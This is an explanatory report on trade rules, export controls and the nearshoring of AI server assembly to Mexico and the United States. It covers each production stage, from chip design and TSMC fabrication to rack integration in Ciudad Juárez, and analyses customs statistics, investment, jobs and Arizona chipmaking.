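# Trade rules, export controls and nearshoring in North America's AI hardware supply chain

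## How AI hardware is made and which rules it meets in North America

Companies train and run AI models on specialized computers called AI servers, which they keep by the thousands in data centers. Each server is built around AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations and the most expensive part of the machine. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Manufacturers now mount many servers in one cabinet, called a rack, and ship the rack as a single unit.

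Hardly any AI hardware is made in a single country. American companies design most of the accelerators, factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the chips, and mostly Taiwanese companies assemble the servers. A growing share of servers is assembled in Mexico, which supplied nearly 40% of US server imports in the second quarter of 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Parts and finished machines therefore cross several borders, where tariffs, trade-agreement rules and export controls apply.

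### One rack, stage by stage

Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that went into production in 2026, shows how long the supply chain is. It links 72 GPUs so tightly that they behave as one accelerator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Nvidia says more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries are involved in making it. About 150 of the partner companies are in Taiwan, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*.

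The rack starts as chip design data in the United States. Nvidia is the leading designer of accelerators, AMD competes with it, and Broadcom helps large data-center operators such as Google design their own chips, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Design needs little physical capital but accounts for about half of the value added in the semiconductor chain, according to an estimate in the OECD's *Understanding the semiconductor value chain*. Nvidia owns no chip factories and pays other companies for every phase of manufacturing. Its *2026 Annual Report* lists the main ones.

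Fabrication is the first physical stage. The factory builds up circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cuts it into separate chips, or dies. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, does this for the Rubin GPU on what the industry calls a 3-nanometer process. Samsung of South Korea also makes wafers for Nvidia. Some of the machines in these factories come from ASML in the Netherlands and Applied Materials in the United States. A paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts 92% of leading-edge fabrication of logic chips, which compute rather than store data, in Taiwan. The figure is based on research from 2021, before TSMC had a working plant in Arizona, so the share is probably somewhat lower now.

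AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, to supply data quickly enough. Its three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that HBM made up about two-thirds of the four leading US chip designers' component costs by the end of 2025.

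Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one module. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections. The modules are large by industry standards. The GB200, from the generation before Rubin, measures 81 by 75 millimeters and holds two GPUs and eight memory stacks, according to I-Connect007's *Inside the AI Hardware Boom*. TSMC does roughly 90% of the world's advanced packaging, so chips fabricated in Taiwan usually stay there for packaging, and the memory is shipped in.

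The stage that limits production has changed over time. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. As TSMC added capacity, memory became the scarce part, and Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027. Epoch AI's data cover only the chip, so they would not show a shortage of assembly lines.

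The finished module is mounted on a printed circuit board, and Chinese manufacturers play a larger role at this stage. WUS is one of the main suppliers of boards for AI servers, alongside Taiwanese firms such as Gold Circuit. A server also needs network equipment, power supplies, cooling parts and metalwork. These thousands of components each cost little compared with the accelerator, but a rack cannot ship without them.

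Most companies that assemble servers from boards and other parts are contract manufacturers, which build hardware to other companies' designs. Nvidia lists the Taiwanese companies Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn) and Wistron among its contract manufacturers. Quanta, Wiwynn and Pegatron, also from Taiwan, build AI servers, and Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell them under American brands. Servers are usually assembled in Taiwan or Mexico, though the United States is catching up. Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin compute tray, the drawer that holds the processors, without cables, fans or hoses, and reports that assembling one takes a minute, down from hours for earlier trays.

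During rack integration, workers install the trays, switches, power equipment and liquid cooling in the cabinet and test them as one machine. Foxconn does this kind of work in the Mexican state of Jalisco, the news agency AFP reported in eNCA's *AI boom lifts Mexico tech exports, complicating Trump trade goals*. The other major center is Ciudad Juárez, across the river from El Paso, Texas. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*, a trade-law essay that cites Financial Times reporting, describes refrigerator-sized racks, some weighing more than two tonnes, leaving Ciudad Juárez by truck for the United States.

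Weight partly explains why the last stages moved and the earlier ones did not. An accelerator module is small and valuable, so shipping it across the Pacific adds little to its price. A loaded rack is heavy and awkward to move, which favors factories within trucking distance of the customer. These factories are also easy to supply, since a container of Asian parts unloaded at Los Angeles or Long Beach can be in Mexico in less than two days.

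### What applies at each border

The table follows the usual route of a rack that a contract manufacturer assembles in Mexico, with Canada as an alternative destination.

| Crossing | What moves | Kinds of rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Taiwan | Chip designs, as data | US export control, which covers technology as well as goods |
| South Korea to Taiwan | High-bandwidth memory | Taiwanese customs classification and tariff; US export control on some memory |
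| Taiwan and China to Mexico | Accelerator modules, boards, partly built servers, power and cooling parts | Mexican customs classification and tariff; US export control on the accelerators |
| Mexico to United States | Finished racks | US customs classification, rule of origin and tariff; any restriction on components |
| United States or Mexico to Canada | Finished servers | Canadian customs classification and tariff; US export control |

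Customs classification comes first because the other import rules depend on it. Every good that crosses a border gets a code from an international list, and an accelerator's code changes as it moves along the supply chain. A bare chip falls under heading 8542, a circuit board for a computer under 8473, and a complete server under 8471. Power supplies, fans and heat exchangers have their own codes when shipped separately.

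On November 25, 2026, the US Trade Representative proposed a new tariff on goods from Taiwan under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that the US government finds unfair. The proposal would exempt servers, circuit boards and chips. It would still apply to power supplies and fans imported separately, unless they are for civil aircraft, as 羅 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news service in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免*. A power supply would therefore be exempt inside a finished rack but subject to the tariff if shipped on its own, at 15% in the main version of the proposal and up to 25% in the alternative. The tariff is not in force. Written comments close on January 5, 2027, and hearings start on January 25.

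A rule of origin determines which country or trade bloc a good counts as coming from. The main one for North America is in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020. A server that meets this rule can enter the United States free of ordinary duty. For most AI servers, the rule sets no minimum share of regional value, so factories in Mexico can use Asian parts. In *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus*, Lee (2026) reported in September that the US government was pressing Mexico for tighter origin rules on AI hardware, chiefly to limit Chinese components.

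The tariff, or import tax, aimed most directly at AI hardware rests on Section 232, which lets the president restrict imports on national-security grounds. President Trump's proclamation of January 14, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), put a 25% duty on a narrow range of advanced chips and on products that contain them. Goods that qualify under a trade agreement, including USMCA, also owe the duty. Hardware that goes into US data centers, including servers, is exempt. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that, largely because of this exemption, US$143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid.

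Mexico and Canada also have import rules, which have so far been light. Mexico excludes information technology products from its tariff measures, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). Canada generally admits servers duty-free, even from Taiwan, under the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement.

Unlike tariffs, which apply to imports, export controls apply to what leaves a country. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company needs a license from the US government to send certain chips, servers and technology to certain countries or customers. The rules also follow US-controlled goods abroad, so they can apply to a shipment that never enters the United States. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to customers in China in December 2024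 alone, before new US controls nearly ended those sales. US export rules do not prevent a rack from crossing the border from Ciudad Juárez to a data center in Texas, but they matter when the accelerators travel from Taiwan to Mexico, and again if the owner wants to send the rack on to a third country.

A component restriction bars or penalizes a finished machine because of a part in it, usually because of who made the part or where. The changes that the US government reportedly wants from Mexico would have much the same effect through the origin test. This kind of rule may take a contract manufacturer the most work to meet, since it has to know the history of thousands of cheap parts as well as the accelerators.

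### Different agencies, different ends

A company can comply fully with US tariff rules and still break US export controls, or the reverse. US Customs and Border Protection administers tariffs, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, administers export controls under the EAR. The stated aim of the January tariff is to encourage domestic manufacturing and reduce reliance on imported chips. Export controls are meant to keep computing power from particular users, above all in China.

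Tariffs and export controls are less separate in Washington than they look at the border. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that BIS also wrote the Section 232 report that recommended the chip tariff. The tariff identifies chips partly by total processing performance, a measure of computing power taken from the EAR, which use it to determine which chips need a license.

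The same shipment can be subject to both the tariff and export controls. In February 2026, the US government licensed the export of small amounts of Nvidia's H200, an older accelerator, to specific customers in China, provided the chips first pass an inspection in the United States. Chips from Asia would have to enter the country, where they would be subject to the 25% tariff, and leave again under an export license. Nvidia said in its *2026 Annual Report* that it had not yet earned anything from the arrangement and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

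### Moving the last stages

Nearshoring means moving production to a country close to the market it serves, which here mainly means Mexico. Reshoring means moving it into the market country itself, the United States. Both are under way, often at the same companies. *Why Wistron opened a factory in Texas* (Chen, 2026) reports that Wistron opened a plant in Fort Worth on July 21, 2026. Wiwynn opened its first US factory on September 14 in El Paso, less than an hour from its plant in Ciudad Juárez. *Why Wiwynn chose El Paso for its first US plant* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company's chief manufacturing officer gave that closeness as the reason, so this kind of reshoring relies on nearshoring more than it replaces it.

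Customers pushed for much of the move to North America. In 2024 and 2025 the large US cloud companies urged their Taiwanese partners to shift AI-related production from China toward Mexico to reduce geopolitical and logistics risk, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan Is Rewiring North America's AI Hardware Chain* (2025). Shao Lin Hu writes in El Financiero's *Lo que no sabías sobre la industria de ensamblaje de servidores* (2026) that the newer US plants were also built at customers' request, and lists risks including tariffs, legal trouble and protesters blocking Mexican roads. Some of these are risks of operating in Mexico, so companies that move there from Asia also take on new risks.

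Meanwhile, the early stages of production have not moved. Mexico does some chip design and some assembly, testing and packaging of chips, but it has no fabrication plants, according to the OECD's *Examining the domestic semiconductor ecosystem*. Its factories rely on imports, so more assembly in Mexico has so far meant more shipments from Taiwan. In the first half of 2026, Mexico bought US$28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan, almost twice as much as in all of 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

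Moving the last stages of production to a factory in Ciudad Juárez or El Paso helps if finished servers from Asia face a tariff or a Chinese assembly plant can no longer ship. It helps much less if a blockade or an earthquake hits Taiwan, because the assembly line would soon run out of accelerators to install. It is hard to judge how much of the overall risk comes from each kind of disruption.

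## Server assembly in Mexico

Mexico sold the United States US$90.8 billion of computer equipment between January and July 2026, more than any other country and nearly twice as much as in the same months of 2025, according to El Economista's *México, primer exportador de equipo de cómputo a Estados Unidos* (2026). Other published totals for the same trade are much lower, partly because customs statistics have no category for AI servers. Tariff heading 8471 covers computer equipment of every kind, including laptops, mice and storage drives. AI servers fall under subheading 8471.50, which covers processing units.

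That subheading accounted for US$70.2 billion of the US$85.4 billion of computer equipment that Mexico exported to all countries in 2025, and for about nine-tenths of the growth in those exports that year, according to figures in *Análisis sectorial de las exportaciones mexicanas de la partida 8471* (2026), a study by the Mexican bank Banco Base.

### How large the trade is

US import records are the best source because they cover the relevant market and allow comparison with other suppliers. Opportimes (2026), a Mexican trade publication, used them for its 2025 totals. The press more often cites three figures for 2026. One is from سميث وموري (2026), *شحنة خوادم تساوي 1000 سيارة*, the Arabic version of a Financial Times article. The others are from the Mexican bank Banamex, as reported by Mexico News Daily, and from S&P Global Market Intelligence.

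| US$ billion | Period | Goods | Destination | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.4 | 2025 | Computer equipment | World | Banco Base |
| 89.9 | 2025 | Computer equipment | United States | Opportimes |
| 46.9 | January–May 2026 | Servers | United States | سميث and موري |
| 60.4 | January–June 2026 | Servers | United States | Banamex, in Mexico News Daily |
| 82.9 | January–June 2026 | "Computer servers" | World | S&P Global Market Intelligence |
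| 90.8 | January–July 2026 | Computer equipment | United States | El Economista |

The figures of US$46.9 billion and US$60.4 billion are consistent if Mexico shipped about US$13.5 billion of servers in June. That is well above the average for the previous five months, but exports were growing quickly. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* gives the lower figure as the total for the first seven months of the year, which cannot be right because the Financial Times article appeared before the United States had published its July data.

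The gap between Banamex and S&P is harder to explain. S&P counts exports to every country, but 93.9% of them went to the United States over the 12 months to June, so excluding the rest still leaves about US$78 billion. El Economista's total for all computer equipment works out at US$13 billion a month, or US$78 billion over six months, the same as S&P's. The rest of the gap is therefore probably because S&P's "computer servers" cover all of heading 8471, while Banamex's servers cover only the processing units. S&P's reported growth of 210.8% for 2025 doesn't fit this explanation, however, as Banco Base has 144.8% for the whole heading and 178.7% for processing units.

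Banamex's market shares also need care because they imply different totals for US server imports. Mexico's US$60.4 billion and 34.5% share imply a total of US$175 billion, while Taiwan's US$72.2 billion and 36% imply US$201 billion. Mexico's share for the half-year would be 42% if measured against the US$143.2 billion of processing units that Hsiao counted in a report on the data center exemption. Mexico therefore supplies between about a third and a little over two-fifths of US server imports, depending on what counts as a server.

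Mexican and US trade records also differ. For 2025, Mexico recorded US$78.3 billion of computer equipment exports to the United States, while the United States recorded US$89.9 billion of imports from Mexico. The growth rates are further apart, at 145% in Mexican data and 86% in US data, largely because Mexico recorded a lower figure for 2024, about US$35 billion against US$48 billion in US data.

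Much of the boom comes from growth in US demand. El Economista reports that US imports of computer equipment rose 85.1% from all countries and 96.3% from Mexico in the first seven months of 2026. Those rates imply that Mexico's share rose from about 34.7% to 36.8% in a year. (El Economista gives 26.8% for 2025, which seems inconsistent with its own growth rates and with Opportimes, whose figures put the share at 36%.) The big change in market share came earlier, when Mexico and Taiwan displaced China. Mexico is still a modest supplier worldwide. *México casi duplica su peso exportador en bienes para la IA* (Tapia, 2026) reports that the country's share of global exports of AI-related goods rose from 2.6% in 2023 to 4.8% in the first half of 2026, while Taiwan, China and Hong Kong together held 42.5%.

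Data for later months show no sign of a slump. US imports of all goods from Mexico, not only computers, rose from US$60.5 billion in July to US$62.2 billion in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from Mexico* (2026).

### Fewer units, or bigger ones?

According to Census data analyzed by the technology industry group CCIA, the number of processing units that the United States imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025, while the average value of each rose three and a half times. In the first eight months of 2026, the number fell another 24% from a year earlier, while total value more than doubled. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) concludes that servers have become more expensive and that Mexico is not sending more machines. CCIA uses this finding and a model of tariff costs to argue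 against tariffs on data-center hardware.

The conclusion holds only if "unit" meant the same thing throughout, and it probably didn't. In March 2026, US customs ruled on the GB300 NVL72, a rack that Pegatron assembles in Mexico to an Nvidia design from the generation before Vera Rubin. It contains 18 compute trays from Taiwan, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) puts both the separate trays and the finished rack under subheading 8471.50. Eighteen trays could therefore count as 18 units if they cross the border separately, but as one unit if they cross in a finished rack. The ruling doesn't cover how importers report quantities, but they would naturally enter a rack as one unit.

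A small shift toward racks would be enough to produce CCIA's numbers for 2026. Suppose that a tray costs the same as the server it replaced, and a rack costs as much as 18 trays. If one in ten of the units arriving in 2026 was a rack, the unit count could fall 24% while the quantity of hardware doubled, with no change in price. Average value per unit also rose at least 2.6-fold in a single year, after taking six years to rise 3.5-fold. Price increases from the memory shortage surely played a part, and newer trays hold more expensive chips, but a jump of that size looks more like a change in what companies ship.

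The unit count therefore can't show whether Mexico sends more computing power or less. A count of accelerators would be a better measure, but customs does not collect one. A falling unit count also does not mean less work for the factories, since workers still have to install, connect and test every tray.

The same ruling complicates the country totals. Customs decided that, for certain extra duties, the Pegatron rack comes from Taiwan because the work in Mexico does not turn the trays into a new product. If importers also declared such racks as Taiwanese in their statistical entries, US data would understate what leaves Mexican factories. That can't explain the gap in 2025, because US records showed more trade with Mexico than Mexican records did, but it could distort the totals as racks make up more of the trade.

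### Who builds what, and where

Most of Mexico's exports of computers and other electronics come from two states. Chihuahua, where Ciudad Juárez is, accounted for 46% in the first three quarters of 2025, and Jalisco, whose capital is Guadalajara, for 23%, according to Banco Base. Taiwanese companies had been making simpler electronics in Juárez for decades before the AI boom, and added server lines to their existing operations. Computers and electronics made up 60% of Chihuahua's exports in 2025, up from 45% the year before, according to the Wilson Center's *Nearshoring and the USMCA Review*. Foxconn's largest project, a plant for servers with advanced Nvidia chips, is outside Guadalajara.

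Most investment figures come from company announcements, many of which The Rio Times collected in *Mexico’s Computer Exports Surged 145% to $85 Billion in 2025*. The Dallas Fed, the US central bank's branch for the region, has tracked the plants on both sides of the border.

| Company | Main sites | Reported investment |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn | Guadalajara area; Chihuahua | US$241 million in Chihuahua; US$137 million in two Mexican subsidiaries, announced in March 2026 |
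| Inventec | Ciudad Juárez | US$450 million, announced in August 2026 |
| Pegatron | Five plants in Ciudad Juárez | Between US$75 million and US$250 million |
| Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary | Ciudad Juárez | Between US$75 million and US$250 million, plus US$150 million across the border in El Paso County |
| Quanta | Northern Mexico | Between US$75 million and US$250 million |

Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity* names Lenovo, which is Chinese, and Celestica, which is Canadian, alongside the Taiwanese builders. Flex, another large contract manufacturer, has so much demand in Jalisco that it turned parking lots into factory space, a Mexican official told AFP in the report that eNCA carried.

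Taiwanese companies have spent a little over US$1.6 billion on Mexican factories since 2020, according to سميث and موري. At the 2026 rate, Mexico ships that much computer equipment to the United States in less than four days. Server assembly needs buildings, test equipment and trained people, but far less capital than a chip factory. That is one reason it could move to Mexico so quickly, and it could presumably move again.

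The boom barely shows up in official investment statistics. Foreign direct investment in computer manufacturing was US$454 million in the first nine months of 2025, up from US$391 million a year earlier, and Banco Base reports that the United States and China were the main sources. The statistics place 69% of the total in Mexico City, which is not a center of server assembly, and show a net outflow of US$19 million for Chihuahua. They are a poor guide to where the plants are, perhaps because they follow the address of a company's registered office or because Taiwanese groups invest through subsidiaries elsewhere.

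### Why the companies chose Mexico

Customer pressure is an often-cited reason for assembling servers in Mexico. It comes partly from US cloud companies that want to move production out of China. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that encouraged Taiwanese manufacturers to build in Mexico. Contract manufacturers that rely on a few very large buyers have little reason to refuse such requests.

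Tariffs help explain the move out of China. Banco Base calculates that in 2025 the United States collected duty worth 0.18% of the value of processing units from Mexico, compared with 30.28% for those from China. Tariffs explain much less about why a company would choose Mexico over Taiwan, because most servers from Taiwan were also entering the United States with little or no duty in 2026. For a Taiwanese manufacturer, a Mexican plant is more of a safeguard in case that treatment ends.

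The reason companies give most clearly for assembling servers in Mexico is proximity to customers. The head of Pegatron's Mexican operations told the Financial Times that the company chose El Paso and Ciudad Juárez because they are in the middle of North America, so finished products reach customers quickly. The customs data fit this account. Texas took 67% of the computer equipment that the United States imported from Mexico in 2025, and Georgia was second with 10%, though some of the machines recorded in Texas may have gone on to other states.

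*Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* also lists lower labor costs, but these probably matter less for AI servers than they did for televisions. The Pegatron executive said that one supervisor oversaw 10 to 20 workers twenty years ago and now oversees about two to four. A Chihuahua official said a truckload of servers is worth as much as a thousand cars, so wages are a very small part of the price.

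### How much of a server is Mexican

The most quoted estimate is that 3% to 7% of a server's value is Mexican, against 39% for a car. It comes from Fernando Alba, deputy economy minister of Chihuahua, who told the Financial Times that Mexico could realistically aspire to 3–7% under current conditions. The article gives no method for his estimate. Others have repeated it less cautiously. By its end, the essay *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* presents the range as what servers already contain, and it adds that the Mexican part is mainly direct labor, factory overhead and local transport.

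The Swiss bank UBS found that imports make up more than 95% of the inputs in Mexican computers and electronics, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers*. This also suggests that Mexico adds little of a server's value, although the figure excludes wages and profit earned there. The components in Pegatron's rack, for example, come from China, Taiwan and Vietnam. Workers in Mexico put the imported trays into the cabinet, connect and fill the cooling system, add the power module and network switch, run the cables, and test the result.

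In the first half of 2026, Mexico imported US$28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan, equal to about a third of the US$82.9 billion it exported in the same category. If most of those machines went on to the United States, roughly a third of the export value had already entered Mexico as servers. Mexico's total imports from Taiwan in the half-year, including chips and boards, were US$43.9 billion, three times as much as a year earlier. Some of the foreign content also appears to come from the United States. Computers and electronics, a broad category that includes parts, make up 21% of US exports to Mexico, according to the Wilson Center.

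Official statistics suggest that the Mexican share used to be higher. *Valor Agregado de Exportación de la Manufactura Global* (2025), from Mexico's national statistics institute (INEGI), measures the domestic content of manufacturing by companies tied into global supply chains. Computer makers contributed 3.8% of the national total of 3.65 trillion pesos in 2024, or US$7.6 billion at that year's average exchange rate of about 18.3 pesos to the dollar. That equals roughly a fifth of Mexico's computer exports that year.

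A fifth is far above 3–7%, but both figures may be about right. If the Mexican contribution had stayed at US$7.6 billion a year, it would have equaled 9% of computer exports in 2025 and less than 5% at the pace of early 2026. These percentages are rough, because the contribution has presumably grown and INEGI's category doesn't exactly match the tariff heading. But they show how the share can fall sharply without any Mexican supplier losing business, because each new generation of accelerators raises the price of the imported components while the cabinet, cabling and labor cost about the same.

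Mexico kept 3–7% of the value of its computer exports in 2025, or between US$2.6 billion and US$6 billion. It kept 39% of the value of its vehicle and parts exports, or US$59 billion of about US$152 billion. Computers have overtaken cars as Mexico's leading export to the United States, but the country still keeps roughly ten to twenty times as much money from cars.

Most AI servers need no minimum regional content to enter the United States duty-free under the USMCA, so a rise in compliance with its rules does not show that more of the supply chain has become local. Pegatron's rack, for example, qualified for USMCA treatment with 18 Taiwanese trays inside. The Rio Times reports that the share of computer exports complying with the rules rose from 48% in 2024 to about 85% in 2025, and takes the increase as a sign of a more local supply chain.

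### Jobs and suppliers

About 60,000 people worked in Mexican computer manufacturing at the end of 2025, against about 800,000 in the auto industry, according to Banco Base's *Exportaciones, insumos y empleo*. Computer exports came to about US$1.4 million per worker that year, compared with about US$190,000 for auto exports.

Banco Base tested whether exports create jobs, using monthly data from January 2018 to February 2026. When auto exports rose 1%, auto employment rose 0.0115% in the same month. The bank found no statistically significant effect for computers, and it presents the two industries as opposites. But the estimate for computers was nearly the same, at 0.0114%, and only less precise, so the model is weak evidence for a contrast. The totals are more persuasive, because computer exports roughly tripled between 2018 and 2025 while, according to Banco Base, employment in the industry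 barely changed.

The wider electronics sector had 331,000 workers at the end of 2025, about 12,000 more than a year before, while Mexican manufacturing as a whole lost 106,000. Electronics employment rose 9% in Chihuahua and was flat in Jalisco despite the server boom there. Total factory employment in Ciudad Juárez peaked in 2023.

Server assembly comes nowhere near replacing the jobs that the auto industry has lost. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* puts the losses at 320,000 over 2024 and 2025, more than five times the workforce in computer manufacturing. Luis Ricardo Rodriguez, a consultant quoted in the essay, expects server plants to hire some former auto workers, especially those with experience in quality control, maintenance or supervision, but many would need technical retraining and some would need English.

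Making parts could bring Mexico more work than assembling servers does. Rodriguez says some multinational electronics companies already buy circuit boards, wiring, metal parts and packaging materials there. Alba thinks the country could also handle cooling equipment and product design, and UBS adds power systems and testing. Cabinets and cooling manifolds are sensible candidates because they are bulky to ship across an ocean. But server makers, unlike carmakers, don't lose duty-free access if they buy too few North American parts, so Mexican suppliers have to beat established Asian ones on price or speed.

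### Mexico's chip plans and local limits

The Mexican government also wants a larger part of the chip industry. Plan México, President Claudia Sheinbaum's industrial strategy presented in January 2025, includes semiconductors among its priority sectors. A month later the government announced Kutsari, a national chip design center with planned sites in Puebla, Jalisco and Sonora. Design is a reasonable place to start because it needs engineers more than expensive equipment. But the center will add to the value of servers only once a factory abroad fabricates its chips and a server maker buys them.

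Mexico has some useful experience in the later stages of chip production. The US company Skyworks, for example, has a trained workforce in Mexicali that assembles and tests radio chips, though this work is much simpler than the advanced packaging that AI accelerators need. UBS names testing and packaging among the more immediate opportunities for Mexico, and argues that the country can earn more from the AI boom without making advanced chips.

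Officials close to the industry doubt that Mexico will fabricate chips. Alba called it very unlikely, citing a lack of engineering and design knowledge and shortages of energy and water. Taiwan's representative in Mexico gave the Financial Times similar reasons why a company like TSMC could not manufacture there, starting with the workforce. Making a complex chip can take more than 1,000 steps and hundreds of engineers, and Mexico does not have enough with the right skills. New power lines and water supplies would take years, and training that many specialists would probably take longer.

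Assembly plants need less of all this, and so far power and water have not stopped them from growing. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* treats both as problems that could get worse as more factories arrive. At the end of 2025, space looked like the tighter limit. Computer factories were using 99.4% of their capacity, and Banco Base concluded that exports could not keep rising without new investment. In the following six months, Mexico exported almost as much computer equipment as in the whole of 2025, if S&P's total covers the full heading. New buildings account for some of that. The rising price of the components in each rack probably does too, because a full factory can double the value of its exports if the machines it assembles are worth twice as much.

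## Chipmaking, packaging and server assembly in the United States and Canada

The United States now has factories for the first and last stages of AI hardware production. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia accelerators in Arizona, and Wistron builds circuit boards for AI servers in Texas. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come in between, still depended heavily on Asia in July 2026, according to TechNews' *晶圓在美、封裝在台！「美國製造」AI 晶片的骨感現實，關鍵環節仍斷鏈* (2026). Accelerator chips made in Arizona therefore have to leave the country before they can be used.

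### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC plans ten chip factories (fabs), two packaging plants and a research center in Arizona, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). One of the fabs makes chips today. The table combines TSMC's targets from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), equipment dates from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and TSMC's October update to investors from 张's *台积电法说会*.

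| Plant | Process | Status in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometer | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometer | Built, with equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2-nanometer and its successor, A16 | Under construction, with equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and related methods | Early construction | Before 2029 |

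TSMC was also preparing the site for a fourth fab by July 2026. It broke ground on a fifth on December 4, without giving a production date.

The process generation determines which accelerators Arizona can make. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a 4-nanometer process, so the first fab can produce them, and in July it made some of the first GPUs for the GB300, according to Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. The newer Rubin GPU needs the 3-nanometer process. Racks with Rubin GPUs began shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), about a year before the second Arizona fab is due to start. The lag looks longer for the 2-nanometer process, which TSMC began using for production in Taiwan at the end of 2025 and promises in Arizona only by the end of the decade.

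Nvidia does not publish the share of its accelerators that begin production in Arizona. The most quoted output figure for TSMC's fab there comes from Apple, which puts production for its own devices at more than 100 million chips in 2026. That figure cannot be used to estimate accelerator output, because phone and watch chips are far smaller than GPUs and each wafer yields many more of them. It does show that Nvidia shares its only advanced TSMC fab in the United States with a very large customer.

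TSMC told investors that over the next few years it would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so Arizona's output could grow quickly without reducing Taiwan's share of the total by much.

### Pledges and subsidies

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from US$12 billion in 2020 to US$265 billion, including US$100 billion added in July 2026. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest increase to the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January, which offers tariff relief to companies that invest. President Trump put the total at US$365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but TSMC said it had not increased its planned investment.

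Most of TSMC's investment is still only planned. The first three fabs, including the one now operating, were the core of an initial US$65 billion project, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC has given no production dates for many of the rest and could delay them if demand for AI chips weakened.

The two main forms of federal support both come from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act provided US$39 billion to encourage companies to build chip factories and created a tax credit for 25% of the cost of a factory, which Congress raised to 35% in July 2025. Only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026 qualify for the credit, a deadline in the 2022 law that Congress left unchanged in 2025. Companies therefore have a good reason to break ground early, so a groundbreaking in 2026 is weak evidence that a factory will open soon.

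The next table lists the largest grants relevant to AI hardware, as the Commerce Department awarded them in late 2024. The dates are company targets as of early 2026.

| Company | Main US projects | Stage | Grant (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Processors in Arizona and Ohio; packaging in New Mexico | Arizona and New Mexico operating; Ohio due in 2030 or 2031 | 7.9 |
| TSMC | Processors in Arizona | One fab operating | 6.6 |
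| Micron | Memory in Idaho and New York | Idaho due in 2027; New York around 2030 | 6.2 |
| Samsung | Processors in Taylor, Texas | Due in 2026 | 4.7 |
| SK Hynix | HBM packaging in Indiana | Due in 2028 | 0.5 |
| Amkor | Chip packaging in Arizona | Under construction, production due in 2028 | 0.4 |

In August 2025 the US government converted what it still owed Intel, together with money from a defense program, into a stake of about 10% in the company. Intel already makes advanced chips in Arizona, mainly its own processors for PCs and servers. The best-known customer for Samsung's Texas plant is Tesla, which signed a US$16.5 billion contract in 2025 for chips of its own design. Both companies add to advanced chipmaking in the United States, but neither is yet a substitute for TSMC in making Nvidia's leading accelerators.

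Memory production is further behind. Micron is American but has made its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Asia, and SK Hynix plans to use its Indiana plant to stack and package memory chips that it fabricates in South Korea. Epoch AI estimated that HBM made up about two-thirds of the leading chip designers' component costs, so most of an accelerator's component value could still be imported even after every Arizona fab opens.

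### The packaging gap

GPU dies made in Arizona need CoWoS packaging, which joins them to their memory. In July 2026, the Blackwell dies from Arizona were still going to Taiwan for this step, according to *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026).

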